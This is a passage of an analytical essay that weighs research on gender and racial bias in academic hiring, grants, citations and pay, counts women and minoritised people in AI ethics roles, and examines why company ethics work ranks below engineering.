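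Williams and Ceci (2015), in *National hiring experiments reveal 2:1 faculty preference for women*, had already found that professors preferred women for tenure-track posts, the junior professorships that can become permanent. They tested 873 professors of biology, engineering, economics and psychology at 371 American institutions. In the main experiment, 363 of them compared invented finalists for a job in their own department and preferred the woman to an equally qualified man by two to one. Only male economists showed no preference.

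WISELI's *Commentary & Media Coverage*, a page from an institute for women in science and engineering at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, collects responses from scholars who ask whether the study's design produced this result. One worry is that professors who see a man and a woman side by side guess the study's purpose and give the answer that looks good. Williams and Ceci tried to rule this out with a further experiment in which 127 professors each rated only one applicant, and the woman was still rated higher.

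For questions of credibility, it matters more that the professors were told colleagues had already rated both finalists 9.5 out of 10, so they did not have to decide whether the woman was competent. When Ceci and Williams later made the man slightly stronger, women's advantage disappeared, according to *Underrepresentation of Women in Science*, an editorial that introduced the new study. Moss-Racusin's team, by contrast, deliberately made their applicant decent but not outstanding, and Jussim grants that some evidence suggests stereotypes affect judgement most when the facts about a person are ambiguous. An ethics worker who reports a fault in a product usually faces similar ambiguity, because no panel has vouched for her report before the team lead reads it.

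Ceci and Williams count seven published experiments with matched applications for tenure-track posts, of which six found a preference for women. The exception, from 1999, is the oldest and the smallest, with 238 participants. Results for junior posts are more mixed. In one experiment, 251 biology and physics professors at eight American universities read a CV for a postdoctoral job, with names that signalled the candidate's sex and race. Physicists rated men as more competent than women with the same CV, and rated white and Asian candidates above Black and Latino ones.

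More recent work points the other way on race too. In *Reversing Bias Rather Than Eliminating It*, the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams, a critic of claims of bias against women, discusses a study by Wu and Dasgupta in which American academics favoured Black and female candidates. Wu and Dasgupta warn that the finding may not hold now, because the Trump administration's 2025 executive orders have discouraged universities from considering diversity in hiring. Stewart-Williams guesses that it would hold, since professors' values have probably changed less than the rules. Neither view has been tested, and hiring decisions made when universities wanted more women and Black staff are weak evidence of whether colleagues believe them once they are in post.

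### Real decisions in universities

Ceci and Williams also worked for five years with the economist Shulamit Kahn, who had disagreed with them in print. Their joint 2023 review covers research on gender bias in academic science from 2000 to 2020. The three agreed that women did as well as men in grants, paper acceptances and letters of recommendation, and had an advantage in tenure-track hiring. They also agreed that women did worse in pay and in students' ratings of their teaching.

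The hiring result draws on records of real appointments as well as experiments. Records published by the National Research Council in 2010 show that in American biology, women earned 45 per cent of doctorates, made up 26 per cent of applicants for tenure-track jobs and received 34 per cent of the offers. In chemistry the figures were 32, 18 and 29 per cent. These records are good evidence that departments were not shutting out the women who applied. They are weaker evidence of favouritism, because the smaller group of women who applied may have been stronger on average than the men. An audit of computer science hiring found that women applied for 6 posts on average and men for 25, and interpreted this as a sign that the women were much more selective.

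Women in the United States were slightly more likely than men to win grants, while men had a significant advantage in Europe and Canada, according to *Exploring Gender Bias in Six Key Domains of Academic Science*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the review.

The teaching ratings come closest to testimonial injustice, since students are judging someone who claims to know things. Women received lower and more abusive ratings than men, even though their students learned as much by measures such as test scores. In one American experiment, students rated a woman lower than a man for the same lecture, but a larger Swedish study of economics students did not find this. The reviewers therefore had only modest confidence in the conclusion.

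*Males Under-Estimate Academic Performance of Their Female Peers in Undergraduate Biology Classrooms* provides some evidence about judgments between peers, which is the relationship most ethics staff have with engineers. Over three runs of a university biology course, men underestimated how well the women in their class were doing, even after accounting for the women's actual performance. This is a direct measure of how people judge what their peers know, although the participants were first-year students rather than engineers.

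Bias can also exist with little visible effect on careers. *The bachelor's to Ph.D. STEM pipeline no longer leaks more women* describes a field experiment in which science and engineering professors ignored emails from prospective doctoral students more often when the sender was a woman. The bias favoured white men in nearly every academic field. Yet women with science degrees went on to a doctorate at about the same rate as men, and the fields with the largest bias were not the ones with the fewest women. Similar rates of doctoral study therefore do not rule out that women were treated worse along the way.

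### Credit for new ideas

A person's work can also lose credit after publication, when others decide whether to build on it. Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, studied this in about 1.2 million doctoral theses, roughly 86 per cent of those that American universities accepted between 1977 and 2015. Software identified the scientific concepts in each thesis and recorded every pair that appeared together for the first time. For example, Lilian Bruch's thesis was the first to link "HIV" with "monkeys". Hofstra and colleagues measured a thesis's novelty by the number of new pairs it contained, and its uptake by the number of later theses that used those pairs. They inferred each author's sex and race from their name.

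Hofstra and colleagues found that women and non-white students introduced more new links between concepts than men and white students in the same discipline, university and year, but later authors took up their links less often. Novel work also helped their careers less. Students whose sex was in the minority in their discipline were about 3.5 per cent less likely than the majority to become research professors at ordinary levels of novelty, and 9.5 per cent less likely at high levels. Hofstra and colleagues conclude that science discounts these students' innovations.

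The data are consistent with that conclusion but do not establish it. Nobody judged whether the links were equally useful, and an unusual link may go unused because it is not useful. Women's new links tended to join concepts from more distant fields, and later authors took up distant links less often regardless of who made them, which explains part of the gap. The difference in uptake may also be small, since even slight differences are statistically significant in a sample of 345,257 theses. The evidence on race is uneven. Later authors took up non-white students' links less often, but uptake had no clear relation to how well a student's race was represented in the discipline.

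The career results are also hard to interpret because Hofstra and colleagues counted who became a professor but could not see who had applied. If women with doctorates apply for fewer posts, as the hiring records for biology and chemistry indicate, fewer of them will become professors even when departments treat them well. Ceci and Williams attribute much of the difference in applications to plans for a family. Fewer applications wouldn't explain why the gap widens as novelty rises, which remains the strongest evidence for a discount.

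Citation counts are one way to test this within AI research. For *Voices of Her* (2023), Ding, Liu and colleagues collected the records of 78,066 AI researchers with at least 100 citations each. They could infer the sex of about half from their first names, and 18 per cent of those were women. The women averaged 1,762 citations, 17 per cent fewer than the average of 2,130 for all researchers in the collection, but they had also published fewer papers. Among researchers who started after 2012, women's papers averaged 45 citations, about 6 per cent fewer than the average of 48 for everyone's papers. Among researchers 21 to 25 years into their careers, the median woman had slightly more citations than the median researcher.

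Raw citation totals therefore exaggerate any discounting of women's work in AI. The 6 per cent figure could still be too high or too low, because Ding and colleagues did not compare papers of equal quality or on the same subject. They also left out everyone with fewer than 100 citations, the group most likely to include people whom the field had ignored.

### Grants to Black scientists

The best evidence on whether work is discounted because of who does it or because of its subject comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards* (Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues, 2019) analysed 157,549 applications from 2011 to 2015 for the NIH's standard research grant, for which scientists choose their own subject. The NIH funded 10.7 per cent of applications from Black scientists and 17.7 per cent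 of those from white scientists.

Hoppe and colleagues followed the applications through each stage to see where the gap arose. Panels of scientists discuss only the better half or so of the applications they receive, and they chose Black scientists' applications for discussion about three-quarters as often as white scientists'. They also gave worse scores, on average, to the Black scientists' applications they did discuss. The institutes that make the final awards did not widen the gap, because they funded Black and white scientists' applications with similar scores at similar rates.

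Software sorted the applications into 150 topics by their wording. Success rates ranged from 7.5 per cent for a topic about ovaries and fertility to 28.7 per cent for one about smell. More than a third of Black scientists' applications fell into eight topics, with characteristic words such as "socioeconomic", "disparity" and "adolescent". Six of the eight had success rates well below average. *Intersectional inequalities in science*, which draws on millions of papers, also finds that scientists' race and sex are strongly related to the subjects they study.

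This resembles the company in the worked example, but here a large gap remained when Hoppe and colleagues compared Black and white scientists within the same topics. Choice of topic accounted for a little over 20 per cent of the funding gap after they controlled for other differences, including applicants' earlier achievements. Wesleyan University's *Institute and Center Award Rates and Funding Disparities* (2020) notes that this figure applies to applications that had already reached discussion, and that topic had little or no effect on which applications got that far.

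*Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates*, a re-analysis whose first author had worked on the 2019 study, found that reviewers scored the topics that Black scientists preferred much as they scored others. But the NIH sends each application to one of 24 institutes and centres with their own budgets, and these topics mostly went to institutes that could fund a smaller share of the applications they received. A topic can therefore have a low success rate even if reviewers don't think little of it. Similarly, an ethics team's proposals may impress every reviewer and still fail because the company has set aside little money for that kind of work, in which case the size of the budget is what needs explaining.

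Some researchers have looked more directly at whether work is discounted because of who did it. *Publications as predictors of racial and ethnic differences in NIH research awards* finds that applications from Black scientists were 13.4 percentage points less likely to win a grant than those from white scientists of similar age and sex. The gap hardly changed when the analysis allowed for academic rank, other grants and professional activities, though differences that such records don't show could still contribute to it. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* reports an experiment in which the NIH had reviewers score real applications both with and without the applicants' identifying details. Removing the details roughly halved the difference between Black and white scientists' scores, because white scientists' scores got worse while Black scientists'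 scores stayed about the same.

Reviewers seem to have given white scientists a bonus for who they were, or for their universities and records, rather than marking Black scientists down. When money is limited, a bonus for one group leaves the other with fewer grants, just as a penalty would. The remaining half of the difference may reflect weaker support at the universities where many Black scientists work, or other disadvantages from earlier in their careers, and some reviewers could still guess who had written an application.

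### Does work lose value because of who does it?

None of this shows whether a subject has low standing because of the people associated with it. *Epistemic Exclusion* (Settles, Jones, Dotson and colleagues, 2021) comes close to that question through interviews with 118 academics of colour at one mainly white American research university. Interviewees described formal rules that count against their research, such as rankings that place journals publishing work on race near the bottom. They also described remarks and slights implying that they were not real scholars.

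Settles and colleagues use "epistemic exclusion" more narrowly than Dotson did in 2014, when the term could apply to anyone in any community. They mean the devaluation of academics of colour and their research that results when a university's evaluation systems combine with colleagues' biases. This definition gives interviewers something they can ask about. It also deliberately treats devaluation of the person and of their work together, because the interviewees often experienced both at once.

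The interviews are good evidence of what these academics went through and of how the two discounts can reinforce each other. They can't show how much of the low regard was undeserved. There were also no white interviewees, and white scholars who publish on race in the same low-ranked journals might have described the formal rules in the same way, though they probably wouldn't have described the same slights.

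Studies of pay offer a firmer test because they can follow the same occupation as its workforce changes. *Occupational Feminization and Pay* (Levanon, England and Allison, 2009) used American census data from 1950 to 2000 to test two explanations of why occupations with more women pay less. Employers may pay less for work once women do it, or men may take the well-paid jobs and leave the rest to women. The study found substantial evidence for the first and little for the second, since a rise in women's share of an occupation tended to come before a fall in its relative pay.

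Tam (1997), in *Sex Segregation and Occupational Gender Inequality in the United States*, argued that mostly female occupations pay less because they require less specialised training, not because the work is devalued. Following each occupation over time partly answers this objection, because it controls for differences in training that stay constant, but not for those that change along with the workforce. The evidence favours some devaluation, but its size is disputed.

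Ceci and Williams report that American women academics earn 18 per cent less than men in the usual salary surveys, but only 3.6 per cent less after allowing for rank, age, discipline and other differences. The adjusted gap is smaller partly because men more often work in highly paid fields such as engineering and finance, and women in lower-paid ones such as education and social work. The 3.6 per cent figure is the better estimate of how much less a woman earns than a man in the same job. But if education pays badly partly because women teach it, the adjustment also removes some of the effect of prejudice on women's pay. The same would apply to AI ethics if women turn out to be over-represented in it.

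### Evidence from technology companies

Nearly all of this research concerns universities, where people judge applications, theses and lectures, but Widder's claim is about technology companies. *Discriminating Systems*, the 2019 review he cites for it, compiles a great deal of evidence about who works in the industry and on what terms.

West and colleagues report that women made up 15 per cent of AI research staff at Facebook and 10 per cent at Google, and that Black people were 2.5 per cent of the workforce at Google and 4 per cent at both Facebook and Microsoft. An analysis of 177 large technology companies found that nearly a third had no women of colour among their executives. A US Department of Labor audit found pay differences between men and women in nearly every job category at Google, far too large to be due to chance. Latina software developers earned up to 20 per cent less than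 white men in the same occupation. A lawsuit by women in technical jobs alleged that Microsoft had investigated more than 100 complaints of sex discrimination and upheld one.

The staff numbers, now more than seven years old, show a shortage of women and Black people but not its cause. Pay gaps within a job category are stronger evidence that companies undervalue some people's work, although experience and seniority can differ within a category. Google's announcement in 2019 that it had been underpaying more men than women seems to contradict West and colleagues. They point out that it covered only one level of one kind of job and ignored bonuses and shares. Because it compared people at the same grade, it also missed the practice of hiring women and people of colour at a lower grade than their skills deserve.

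The accounts closest to Widder's statement come from women at Microsoft, who described in a 2019 email thread how managers had repeatedly passed them over for promotion, sidelined them and demeaned them in meetings. Dozens of similar accounts make a general problem at the company more likely, but each woman could see only her own side of what happened, and nobody had compared her treatment with that of a man who had done the same work. Records of staffing, pay and complaints cannot provide that comparison either.

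## Are women and minoritised people over-represented in AI ethics roles?

West and colleagues collected staffing figures that show few women and very few Black people in AI. Widder's sentence implies that those who do work in AI tend to work on ethics. Counts could test this, but they are easy to misread, because a group can be over-represented in a job and still hold a minority of the posts.

Suppose a company employs 1,000 people on AI, including 200 women, and 50 of the 1,000 form an ethics team that includes 18 women. Women hold 36 per cent of the ethics posts and 20 per cent of all the AI posts, so they are over-represented in ethics by a factor of 1.8. Men still outnumber women on the team by 32 to 18, so if the engineers look down on the team, most of the people they look down on are men. The other 182 women work on something other than ethics.

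Nobody appears to have published a count of women and minoritised people among companies' ethics staff. The closest evidence comes from counts of authors, samples of interviewees, figures on AI jobs in general and a survey of a related profession. It fairly consistently shows that women make up a larger share of people in ethics than in the rest of AI, though not a majority. It does not show a larger share of Black people in ethics.

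### Women among the authors

Acuna and Liang (2021), in *Are AI ethics conferences different and more diverse*, compared the authorship of 381 papers at two AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, with that of 14,179 papers at ten leading computer science conferences, all from 2018 to 2020. A program estimated each author's sex and race from their name. It classed 67.6 per cent of the ethics authors as men, against 78.8 per cent of the others, which leaves about 32 and 21 per cent for women. Women were therefore about one and a half times as common among authors at the ethics conferences, and the gap is too large to be due to chance.

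These figures are old, and both kinds of conference were changing quickly. Acuna and Liang found that men's share fell by 12 percentage points at the ethics conferences and 9 at the others between 2018 and 2020, but the difference between the two rates of decline was not statistically significant.

More recent figures come from natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive of papers, for 15 topics and took the 50 authors its search engine ranked as most relevant to each. Three of the topics were "bias", "fairness" and "ethics", and the other 12 included machine translation and speech recognition. Tint looked for pronouns on university pages, in news stories and on authors' own websites, rather than guessing anyone's sex from a name, and found them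 for all but one of the 750 people. Women made up 34.7 per cent of the 150 authors on the fairness-related topics and 17.8 per cent of the 600 on the others.

The lower figure agrees with that of Ding and colleagues, who found that 18 per cent of the AI researchers whose sex they could infer were women. The conference figures may exaggerate the gap. Almost half the authors at the computer science conferences were Asian, and Chinese names written in Latin letters often do not reveal a person's sex. A program that tends to class doubtful names as male would overstate the share of men at those conferences. Tint's method avoids this problem and finds a larger gap.

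However, a search engine's ranking favours people who publish often on a topic, so the sample provides little evidence about junior researchers. "Bias" also has a technical meaning in machine learning, and some of the people listed under it may not work on fairness. Women are concentrated in some technical subjects too, as their share of the 12 other topics ranges from 8 per cent in speech recognition to 40 per cent in question answering. The latter figure is the same as for "bias" and higher than for "ethics" (34 per cent) or "fairness" (30 per cent).

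The size of the gap also depends on the comparison. Tint cites a 2020 estimate that women were about 29 per cent of all authors in natural language processing, which would make 34.7 per cent only a slight over-representation. Tint's own comparison is fairer because it compares prominent authors with other prominent authors, and women may be a smaller share of prominent authors than of all authors.

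The reasons women are more common on these topics matter for the claim, because choosing a subject is different from being steered into it. Tint suggests several causes without testing them. People harmed by biased systems may choose to study bias, fairness groups may be more welcoming, and students may follow role models who resemble them. Large technology companies may also contribute, because they employ many of the leading women in AI and fund research that discusses ethics. Tint calls the result partly a failure, since other fields have excluded marginalised researchers, and partly a success, since fairness research has included them.

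*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) provides a third count, from a comparison of 21 major guidelines for ethical AI. The guidelines that named their authors listed 43 women and 73 men, so women made up 37.1 per cent. Hagendorff cites this figure as evidence that men chiefly shape the discussion of AI ethics, and men were the majority. But 37.1 per cent is also about twice women's share of AI researchers, which supports the claim that women are over-represented.

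However, that figure depends heavily on three documents from AI Now, a research institute led by women. Women were 13 of their 20 authors, and without these documents women's share falls to 31.3 per cent. The guidelines that concentrated most on technical solutions were written by 12 men and one woman. Many of the other authors were not AI researchers, so AI research is not an obvious comparison for them. The European Commission's and the Obama administration's guidelines, for instance, came from government.

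### Black, Asian and white authors

The conference figures do not support the idea that Black people are over-represented in AI ethics. Acuna and Liang report that Black people made up 3.4 per cent of authors at the ethics conferences and 2.7 per cent at the computer science conferences, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both figures are similar to the 2.5 to 4 per cent that West and colleagues report for the whole workforces of Google, Facebook and Microsoft.

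White authors made up 52 per cent of authors at the ethics conferences and 37.2 per cent at the computer science conferences, and their share at the ethics conferences rose between 2018 and 2020. Much of the difference between the conferences is probably geographical. Authors at Chinese institutions accounted for 19 per cent of the computer science total, but for only eight authorships at the ethics conferences over three years. American institutions accounted for 42 per cent of the computer science total and 74 per cent of the ethics total. If hardly any of the authors in China were white or Black, removing them from the computer science total raises the white share to about 46 per cent and the Black share to about 3.3 per cent. The ethics conferences' 52 per cent has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way, so after this rough correction the two kinds of conference had much the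 same racial make-up.

Names predict race less reliably than sex, especially in the United States, where many Black and white people have the same names. If the program missed half the Black authors everywhere, the true shares would be 6.8 and 5.4 per cent, and the comparison would look much the same. Uneven errors would distort it more, and with such small shares even a few dozen wrong guesses could create or hide a gap.

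The answer also depends on whether Asian researchers count as minoritised. At the computer science conferences they were the largest group, at 48.6 per cent. In *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (2025), a survey of people who work on AI, 70 per cent of respondents were Asian, 13 per cent were white and very few were Black. Asian researchers can still have little power relative to their numbers, in an American company for example, while those at a university in Beijing belong to the majority there. Counting all non-white authors together, wherever they work, would make AI ethics appear less diverse than the rest of computer science. That result would be arithmetically correct but almost useless for judging people's standing within a company.

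Tint recorded the continent where authors work, not their race. Asian institutions employed 10 per cent of the fairness authors and 27 per cent of the others, which again suggests that AI ethics is a more Western field. All three researchers based in Oceania and one of the two based in Africa worked on fairness-related topics, but these numbers are too small to show a pattern.

None of these counts can show whether Black women are over-represented, because each reports sex and race separately. Black women could be heavily over-represented among ethics authors while Black men are scarce, and the total for Black authors would still be near 3 per cent. The counts also don't cover disability or sexuality. Tint warns that relying on public pronouns may misclassify some people and overlook transgender and non-binary researchers.

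### From authors to employees

Authorship can show who is interested in AI ethics, but it is an indirect measure of whom companies hire to work on it. A professor who publishes on fairness may never have worked in a company, and an employee who runs a company's ethics reviews may never publish. Google, IBM and Microsoft together accounted for about 11 per cent of authorships at the two ethics conferences. A quarter of the people who published at those conferences also published at the computer science ones.

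Studies of company staff are more detailed but much smaller. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, of whom 60 per cent were men and about half were white. Four of the 25 worked in machine learning without any focus on ethics, so men made up between 52 and 71 per cent of the other 21, depending on how many of those four were men. *It is currently hodgepodge* (2023) draws on interviews with 23 practitioners who did some responsible AI work, 10 of whom were women.

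Both samples probably overstate women's share of the real workforce. Recruiters for *It is currently hodgepodge* were told to find a varied group, with sex as one of the criteria. Ali and colleagues also looked for people of different backgrounds, and approached more than 150 to get their 25 participants. Many of those who refused cited confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, and it is unclear whether they differed from those who agreed. Choosing participants this way is appropriate for interviews meant to capture a range of experiences, but the resulting samples cannot be used to measure the makeup of the workforce.

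Deng and colleagues' larger review of 161 studies does not fill the gap, because its overview breaks participants down by country but not by sex or race. Of those studies, 130 included people in the United States and only nine included people in Asia.

Recent figures for AI jobs in general can at least serve as a benchmark. LinkedIn found that women got 26 per cent of American AI jobs filled in 2025 and 50 per cent of other jobs, as Burleigh (2026) reports in *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills*. The hiring figures come from LinkedIn members' profiles, according to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026), so they exclude people without a profile. Among existing jobs, women hold 27 per cent of AI roles at AI companies and 31 per cent at other companies, according to Carrier Management (2026).

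These averages combine very different jobs. Men got 82 per cent of the new posts as "member of technical staff", a common title for researchers and engineers in AI laboratories, and the median advertised pay for that job is $223,000. Data annotators, who label the examples AI systems learn from, are about half women, and their median pay is $51,000. In senior roles, women hold 20 per cent of head of AI posts and, across 27 countries, 13 per cent of the top technical posts at AI companies. LinkedIn does not report ethics roles separately in its published figures.

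If women hold between a third and two-fifths of ethics posts, as the counts of authors and interviewees loosely suggest, they are over-represented compared with AI jobs as a whole, more so compared with technical staff, and under-represented compared with jobs outside AI. The comparison with jobs outside AI is relevant because ethics teams recruit from outside engineering. In *It is currently hodgepodge*, 12 of the participants had a technical background, and others came from business, law, journalism and ethics. A company that hires lawyers and social scientists for its ethics team will probably have more women on it than in its engineering department, even if nobody has steered female engineers towards ethics. Engineering is still the right comparison for the question of credibility, though, because ethics staff have to convince engineers.

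### Governance professionals

Many companies now call this work AI governance and give it to staff who already handle privacy or legal compliance. *AI Governance in Practice Report 2025* (2025), from the professional association IAPP and the software company Credo AI, found that the privacy department had main responsibility for AI governance in 22 per cent of organisations, the legal department in another 22 per cent and the IT department in 17 per cent. Very few had a separate department for it. One reason direct figures are lacking is that there is often no ethics team to count.

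The association's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025) drew on more than 1,600 responses from individuals and included AI governance staff for the first time. The published summary covers their pay, including a median of $221,000 for technical AI governance roles in the technology sector, but gives no breakdown by sex or race.

The earlier IAPP (2023) survey reports respondents' sex, though only for privacy work. Of more than 1,400 respondents, 48 per cent were women, 48 per cent were men, and the rest were non-binary or did not say. Women's average basic pay was almost exactly the same as men's. The respondents were members who chose to answer, from over 60 countries and many industries, and most did not work on AI. With those limits, the survey suggests that women may hold about half the posts in companies where privacy staff handle AI ethics, a much larger share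 than in AI engineering.

Women's share of the profession varied by role and seniority. They were 27 per cent of the privacy engineers and 24 per cent of the cybersecurity staff, but 59 per cent of the privacy analysts, the lowest-paid role in the survey. They held 35 per cent of the posts at the top of organisations and 60 per cent of those six or more levels down. They were also two-thirds of the "privacy champions", employees who have another job and spend less than a quarter of their time on privacy. These champions are the nearest equivalent in the survey to the volunteers who do some of the ethics work at technology companies.

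## Why does ethics work rank below engineering?

Men probably still hold most AI ethics posts, so an explanation of the posts' low standing has to start with the work itself. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who studied people building AI systems, gave an early explanation. Her essays came out posthumously in 2001 as *Studying Those Who Study Us*, and Widder takes much of his argument from them.

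### What counts as real work

The AI researchers Forsythe observed used the word "work" only for building systems. They did not count meetings, grant applications, or "knowledge elicitation", the interviews in which they gathered people's knowledge to write into a program. They needed these interviews but found them boring.

Forsythe also described a "deletion of the social". The researchers respected knowledge in codified, technical form and neglected what people know about each other and their circumstances. A medical program might store which symptoms point to which disease, for example, but not how a nurse can tell that a patient is playing down his pain. Forsythe thought this habit helped explain why the medical systems she studied failed to make useful diagnoses.

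She therefore saw the deletion mainly as a fault in the products. Widder applies the idea to AI ethics, where people claim to know how a product will affect particular users in particular circumstances. Colleagues who don't regard that as knowledge won't expect to learn much from an ethics team. They also don't count much of what the team does, such as interviewing people and writing documents, as work.

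Rules about which tasks count as real work can also exclude people. Women in the laboratories Forsythe studied worked as administrators or secretaries. Their colleagues did not count these jobs as real work, so they did not regard the women as members of "the lab". A male secretary might also have been excluded, but Forsythe believed that colleagues overlooked these jobs because they saw them as women's jobs. This is close to what Davis calls content-based testimonial injustice.

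Forsythe watched people write programs very unlike today's, so her observations need newer support. *Abstracted Away* (Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, 2026) provides some. In it, three graduate students analyse their own experience in American computer science through three narratives, drawn from 16 hours of discussion recorded over six months. In one, established researchers advise them not to become "merely" the "ethics person" in their field, because colleagues would then overlook their computing skills. The students also heard that some laboratories distinguish "technical" researchers, who extend what AI can do, from "ethics" researchers, who study or reduce its harmful uses.

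In another narrative, students in an introductory data science course had to predict insurance risk from medical records, after first deleting patients whose data were far from the norm. For a discussion question, they had to consider the people they had deleted, for whom the model would probably work less well. Whatever they answered, they had to continue with the reduced data, and a program marked the result. Marks for the final project depended on a leaderboard of model performance. A student could learn from this that ethics is something to consider briefly before the real work.

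The three students found each other through a shared discomfort and use Fricker and Widder to interpret it, so their accounts are not an independent test of the theory. The accounts also describe universities, not companies. The advice about the "ethics person" is still useful evidence because it came from well-meaning people who presumably knew how their colleagues judge a career.

### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

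In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd attribute the difficulties of ethics staff to three beliefs that are common in technology companies. Technological solutionism is the belief that social problems have technical solutions, for example, that a biased hiring program needs a better algorithm. Meritocracy is the belief that the most able people rise, which makes it natural to trust a company's engineers with its ethical questions. Market fundamentalism is the belief that the market is the best judge of what to build.

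These beliefs would hold ethics work back in different ways. An engineer who trusts in meritocracy may doubt that the ethics team knows anything he doesn't, which lowers the team's credibility. A manager who defers to the market may believe the team's report and still ship the product. Solutionism leaves no room for the advice that a feature should not use AI at all, which several ethics workers described to Ali and colleagues.

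Ali and colleagues studied how such beliefs take effect through everyday arrangements. They held 25 interviews and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and similar events. One of the four interviewees who did not work on ethics, a director at a large technology company, bristled when they asked if he had ever consulted its fairness team. He said that the company was "well-managed" and that ethical problems rarely came up. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company, including his part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms.

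Ethics workers described most engineers and product managers as agreeable and often keen to help, but felt unsupported by senior managers. One former ethics worker said that no vice-president would defend the team if it got in the way of a product launch.

Launches took priority nearly everywhere. Senior managers set the dates, partly to impress investors, and product managers controlled the time and money that an ethical review would need. One interviewee summed up their replies as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch," though she added that nobody was hostile. If a dataset was faulty, ethics staff sometimes had to persuade the product team to pay for a new one out of its own budget. Teams often asked for a review only after training the model, when changes were hardest to make. Reviews went better when ethics staff joined at the design stage.

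Ethics also fits badly into the way companies measure success. They judge teams by a few figures, such as revenue or monthly users, and call the most important one the "North Star" metric. One interviewee, a doctoral student, had interned at a company that made its money from users' engagement. His team had to prove that the platform's harms would cost the company more than restricting engagement would. He saw no such concrete proof while he was there, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to producing any. Without it, the company kept favouring engagement.

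This is a real case like that of the invented firm whose reviewer could submit only evidence from its logs. But the company may have understood the harm and declined to pay to prevent it, in which case nobody's knowledge went unrecognised.

Even willing engineers wanted a target score. When one ethics worker recommended software for testing fairness, they asked him what score they had to reach, such as 80 or 85 per cent. Often neither the law nor the research specified one. Some product teams also feared that a fairness measure would make their models less accurate, though an interviewee who often heard this objection said that it didn't happen in practice.

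The third obstacle was reorganisation. Technology companies rearrange their teams often, just as they release software in small steps and change direction quickly. The student intern had three bosses in three months. Reorganisation is a nuisance for engineers too, but it affects ethics staff more, because they have little formal authority and depend on knowing people. One of them routinely found out who had the most influence on a product team before he presented his results to it, and he would have to start again after a reorganisation.

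Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of an ethics team at their company. Six acquaintances of the researchers can't show how common this is, and some of the companies may not have had an ethics team. But the replies suggest that some product managers have no opinion of ethics staff at all.

Much of this evidence is about the low priority given to ethics work. The product managers who said they had no time were not doubting what the ethics staff told them, so their refusals should not be read as credibility deficits. Time alone does not explain the low priority, because security and privacy reviews can also slow down a launch, yet interviewees said those checks were formal and wanted the same for ethics. A few worked at companies that assessed the likely effects of every new product and required a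 committee to approve the sensitive ones. They mostly liked this system, and many interviewees wanted regulation, with fines, to give senior managers a reason to adopt something similar. Ethics work seems to rank low partly because, in most companies, skipping it has had no consequences.

### Chores

Widder's interviews show how engineers regard ethics work when they have to do it themselves. He spoke to 75 people between early 2021 and late 2023, including 57 men, 13 women and four non-binary people. Most worked in companies, and the rest included academics, open-source developers and activists. He often asked them which part of their work excited them and which was a chore. The most common chore was the paperwork for releasing a new system, which included ethics questionnaires and often a model card. One interviewee called the steps a "trap", and another called them "light work".

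These answers are good evidence that engineers dislike ethics in the form it reaches them. They are weaker evidence of contempt for ethics itself, because release paperwork also covers other things, and engineers might complain just as much about a security form. Widder cites earlier research in which writing documentation earned less respect than writing code, and preparing data earned less than building models. The questionnaires and model cards that made ethics a routine part of releases may therefore have given it the low status of paperwork.

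One of the women, a machine-learning engineer with a master's degree, worked out the release steps for one product. After that, her colleagues left the steps to her every time, saying she knew how to do them. She was the only woman on her team, and Widder compares her to the women in Forsythe's laboratories. The comparison is plausible, but her colleagues could have given the same reason to a man who had worked out the steps first, and nobody knows whether they would have left the work to him. Another interviewee's team assigned these tasks at random.

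Whatever the reason, the arrangement would leave her less time for the work that earns respect, and her colleagues would get used to seeing her as the person who does the forms. If this often happens to women, the low rank of ethics work can lower the standing of women who were hired as engineers and have never held an ethics post.

### Turning ethics into numbers

Some interviewees tried to raise the standing of ethics by making it look more like engineering. One engineer complained that filling in a model card is "subjective", because a colleague with the same model and data might give different answers. His team had begun to automate the cards with software that calculates figures from the model and data, and he wondered whether a person needed to answer the questions at all.

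"Model Cards for Model Reporting" (2019) proposed a standard format so that people in different institutions could ask questions about a model, and presented it as one measure among several. If two engineers disagree about whether a system could harm migrants, their disagreement may be the most useful thing a card could record, but software that calculates a single answer removes it.

Widder accepts that model cards and similar quantitative tools make AI ethics legitimate, but he thinks they do so "in equal and opposite measure" to the damage they cause to knowledge that comes from lived experience. Each success of quantified ethics work reinforces the idea that only what can be counted matters.

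This could happen at the invented comment-page firm. Suppose it starts publishing an automated model card. The first card shows how much more often the filter deletes Black users' harmless posts than other users', and the managers can no longer ignore the gap. A year later the card shows the gap almost closed, because Black users have changed how they write. The reviewer's interviews with them, which were already easy to dismiss, are now even easier to dismiss because they contradict an official figure that looks like progress.

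One of Widder's interviewees, who makes deepfakes (realistic fake videos of people) as part of a professional community, wanted an "objective" debate about their benefits and disadvantages. He believed about 90 per cent of deepfakes were pornographic, but said nobody knew how many users made them, and he doubted most were good enough to cause concern. He treated the lack of a count as a reason to take the harm less seriously, although the women in such videos could have told him a good deal about it.

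The best reply to Widder is that numbers have also served marginalised people. In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and found that accuracy varied with sex and skin type. A Black woman whose photograph such a program gets wrong can't tell from her own case whether the error is part of a pattern, but she can find out from a count of errors across many people. Witnesses have since cited the study before the US Congress, and the failure it documented became one of the best known in AI, though some people publicly disputed the findings.

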